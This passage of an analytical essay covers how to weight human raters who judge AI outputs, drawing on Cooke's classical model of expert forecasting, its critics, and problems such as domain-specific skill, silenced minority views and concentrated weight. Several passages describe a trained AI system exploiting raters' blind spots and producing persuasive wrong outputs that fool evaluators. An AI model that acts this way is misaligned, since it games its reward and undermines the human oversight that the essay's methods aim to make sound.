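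They also explain why the manager's ratings are necessary when fewer than half of the raters are reliable. Dishonest raters could then copy the honest group's pattern exactly but apply it to a shuffled list of items, and the labels alone would not be enough to tell the groups apart.

In the five-rater example, the labels split the raters into a group of three and a group of two. A manager who checks ten outputs at random has a 98% chance of including at least one persuasive output. One is enough to show which group is right, provided the manager isn't fooled by it too.

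### Evidence from expert forecasting

The longest practical test of performance weights comes from risk analysis, where organisations ask experts about quantities that nobody can yet measure. In the classical model, a method developed by Roger Cooke, experts first answer *calibration questions* from their field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analysts do or soon will. In one American study of food poisoning, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella, and the correct answer was 200.

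For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Cooke's method scores each expert on two things. *Statistical accuracy* is the probability of seeing a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the expert's stated probabilities were right. *Informativeness* measures how narrow the ranges are. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off usually get no weight.

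*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 32 of the studies when both methods were scored on the same questions used to set the weights. For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the questions and scored both methods on the rest, and performance weighting won in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least that lopsided would be 0.001.

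*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended this to 49 studies. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of them because they were more informative, although their average statistical accuracy on new questions was lower (0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights).

Critics have questioned whether performance weights have a real advantage. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights give experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly, and how well they perform on new questions. In 14 studies, Clemen left out one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights did better in nine of the studies, which could be due to chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage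 across 28 studies, but not when they increased the number to 40.

Cooke (2008) called performance on new questions the most important issue that Clemen raised. Colson and Cooke argue that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and the coin lands on each side equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, and together they correctly give tails a 50% chance. If we leave out one toss that landed tails, the expert who favours heads looks four times as credible, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%. We then test that forecast on the toss we left out. This objection seems right, though most of the later evidence in favour of performance weighting comes from its inventor and co-authors.

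Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts were due to luck. They repeatedly shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel. Performance differed much more within the real panels than within the shuffled ones, so some experts really were better across the questions in the study. The test doesn't show whether they would still be better a year later.

The practical gain from weighting experts by performance seems modest. Cooke and colleagues used the average of experts' middle estimates as a benchmark. The benchmark's errors were typically 1.65 times as large as those of performance-weighted forecasts, and 1.46 times as large as those of forecasts that combined the experts' full ranges with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were, and weighting by performance reduced errors by only about another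 12%.

This is fair evidence that weighting people by their scores on test questions can improve a group's judgment. It carries over best when the test questions resemble the real work, as calibration questions are meant to. But an AI system's outputs may change during training to suit whoever has the most weight, which didn't happen with the quantities these experts estimated.

### Skill in one subject may not carry over

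Suppose a rater is right 95% of the time on poetry and 60% on chemistry. If they rate equal amounts of both, their overall accuracy is 77.5%, which gives them a log-odds weight of 1.24. That is less than half the 2.94 they should get on poetry and three times the 0.41 they should get on chemistry.

Separate weights for each subject fix this but require more testing. By the earlier calculation, it takes about 33 test items with flaws to tell a reviewer who catches 70% of flaws from one who catches 90%, so ten subjects would take about 330 items per person. A developer can save some of this work by starting from a rater's overall score and shifting towards their score in each subject as results come in, as PEBS does with slopes. Until a subject has been tested, it makes sense to keep raters' weights for it close to equal.

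### Weights can silence minority values

Suppose half of the comparisons depend on facts and half on moral views, and a minority of raters gets every factual comparison right but always disagrees with the majority on the moral ones. These raters agree with the majority only 50% of the time, so their weight based on agreement would be ln(0.5/0.5), which is zero. Their judgments would not count at all, even on the factual comparisons.

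Huang and colleagues write that the true preference in their model is a statistical summary and isn't meant to impose a single correct answer. But in practice, a rater who often sides with the minority tends to get a lower reliability score, and RGPO gives less weight to pairs that people disagree on.

The best reply is to base weights only on test items that have a factual answer, and to apply them only to factual judgments. On moral questions, a developer who wants to know what the public thinks should count everyone equally. Separating the two isn't always possible, because many comparisons mix fact with taste or morality. If some groups do worse on the factual test, for example because it is in their second language, weights on mixed comparisons will still reduce those groups' influence on moral questions. A developer can check for this by comparing the weighted pool with the unweighted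 one.

### Fewer people left to satisfy

Concentrated weights also make the outcome depend on fewer people. A common measure is

effective number of raters = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

Suppose five raters have weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The squares of the weights add up to 0.335, so the pool is worth about 1/0.335, or roughly three, equally weighted raters. It is worth even less if the two raters with the most weight tend to make similar mistakes, a problem the earlier formula for the effective number of raters took into account.

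For a vote, even three is too high, because the two heaviest raters hold 80% of the weight. Any output that satisfies both passes, whatever the other three think. With equal weights, it would have to satisfy three of the five. In training, the system gains as much from exploiting one heavy rater's blind spot as from exploiting eight raters with a weight of 0.05 each.

Skilled raters should have fewer blind spots, so concentrating weight on them can still be worthwhile. In Cooke's studies, performance weights had their largest advantage when all the weight went to one expert. But in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training the model led even screened, hard-working evaluators to approve many more wrong answers. A rater's skill at judging earlier outputs may therefore not justify a high weight on later ones.

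Capping the weights limits this dependence. If the cap is 25%, the developer redistributes any excess to the other raters in proportion to their weights, up to the same cap. The five weights then become 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The effective number of raters rises to about 4.6, and no two raters can outvote the other three.

The cap can also lower accuracy. In the panel with one rater at 90% and four at 70%, the best rater holds 39% of the weight. Reducing that to 25% turns the weighted vote into a simple majority, and accuracy falls from 91.7% to 89.0%. That loss is reasonable if the system under review has been trained on these raters' verdicts and may have learned what the best of them misses. If the system has had no chance to adapt to the raters, the cap lowers accuracy with little benefit.
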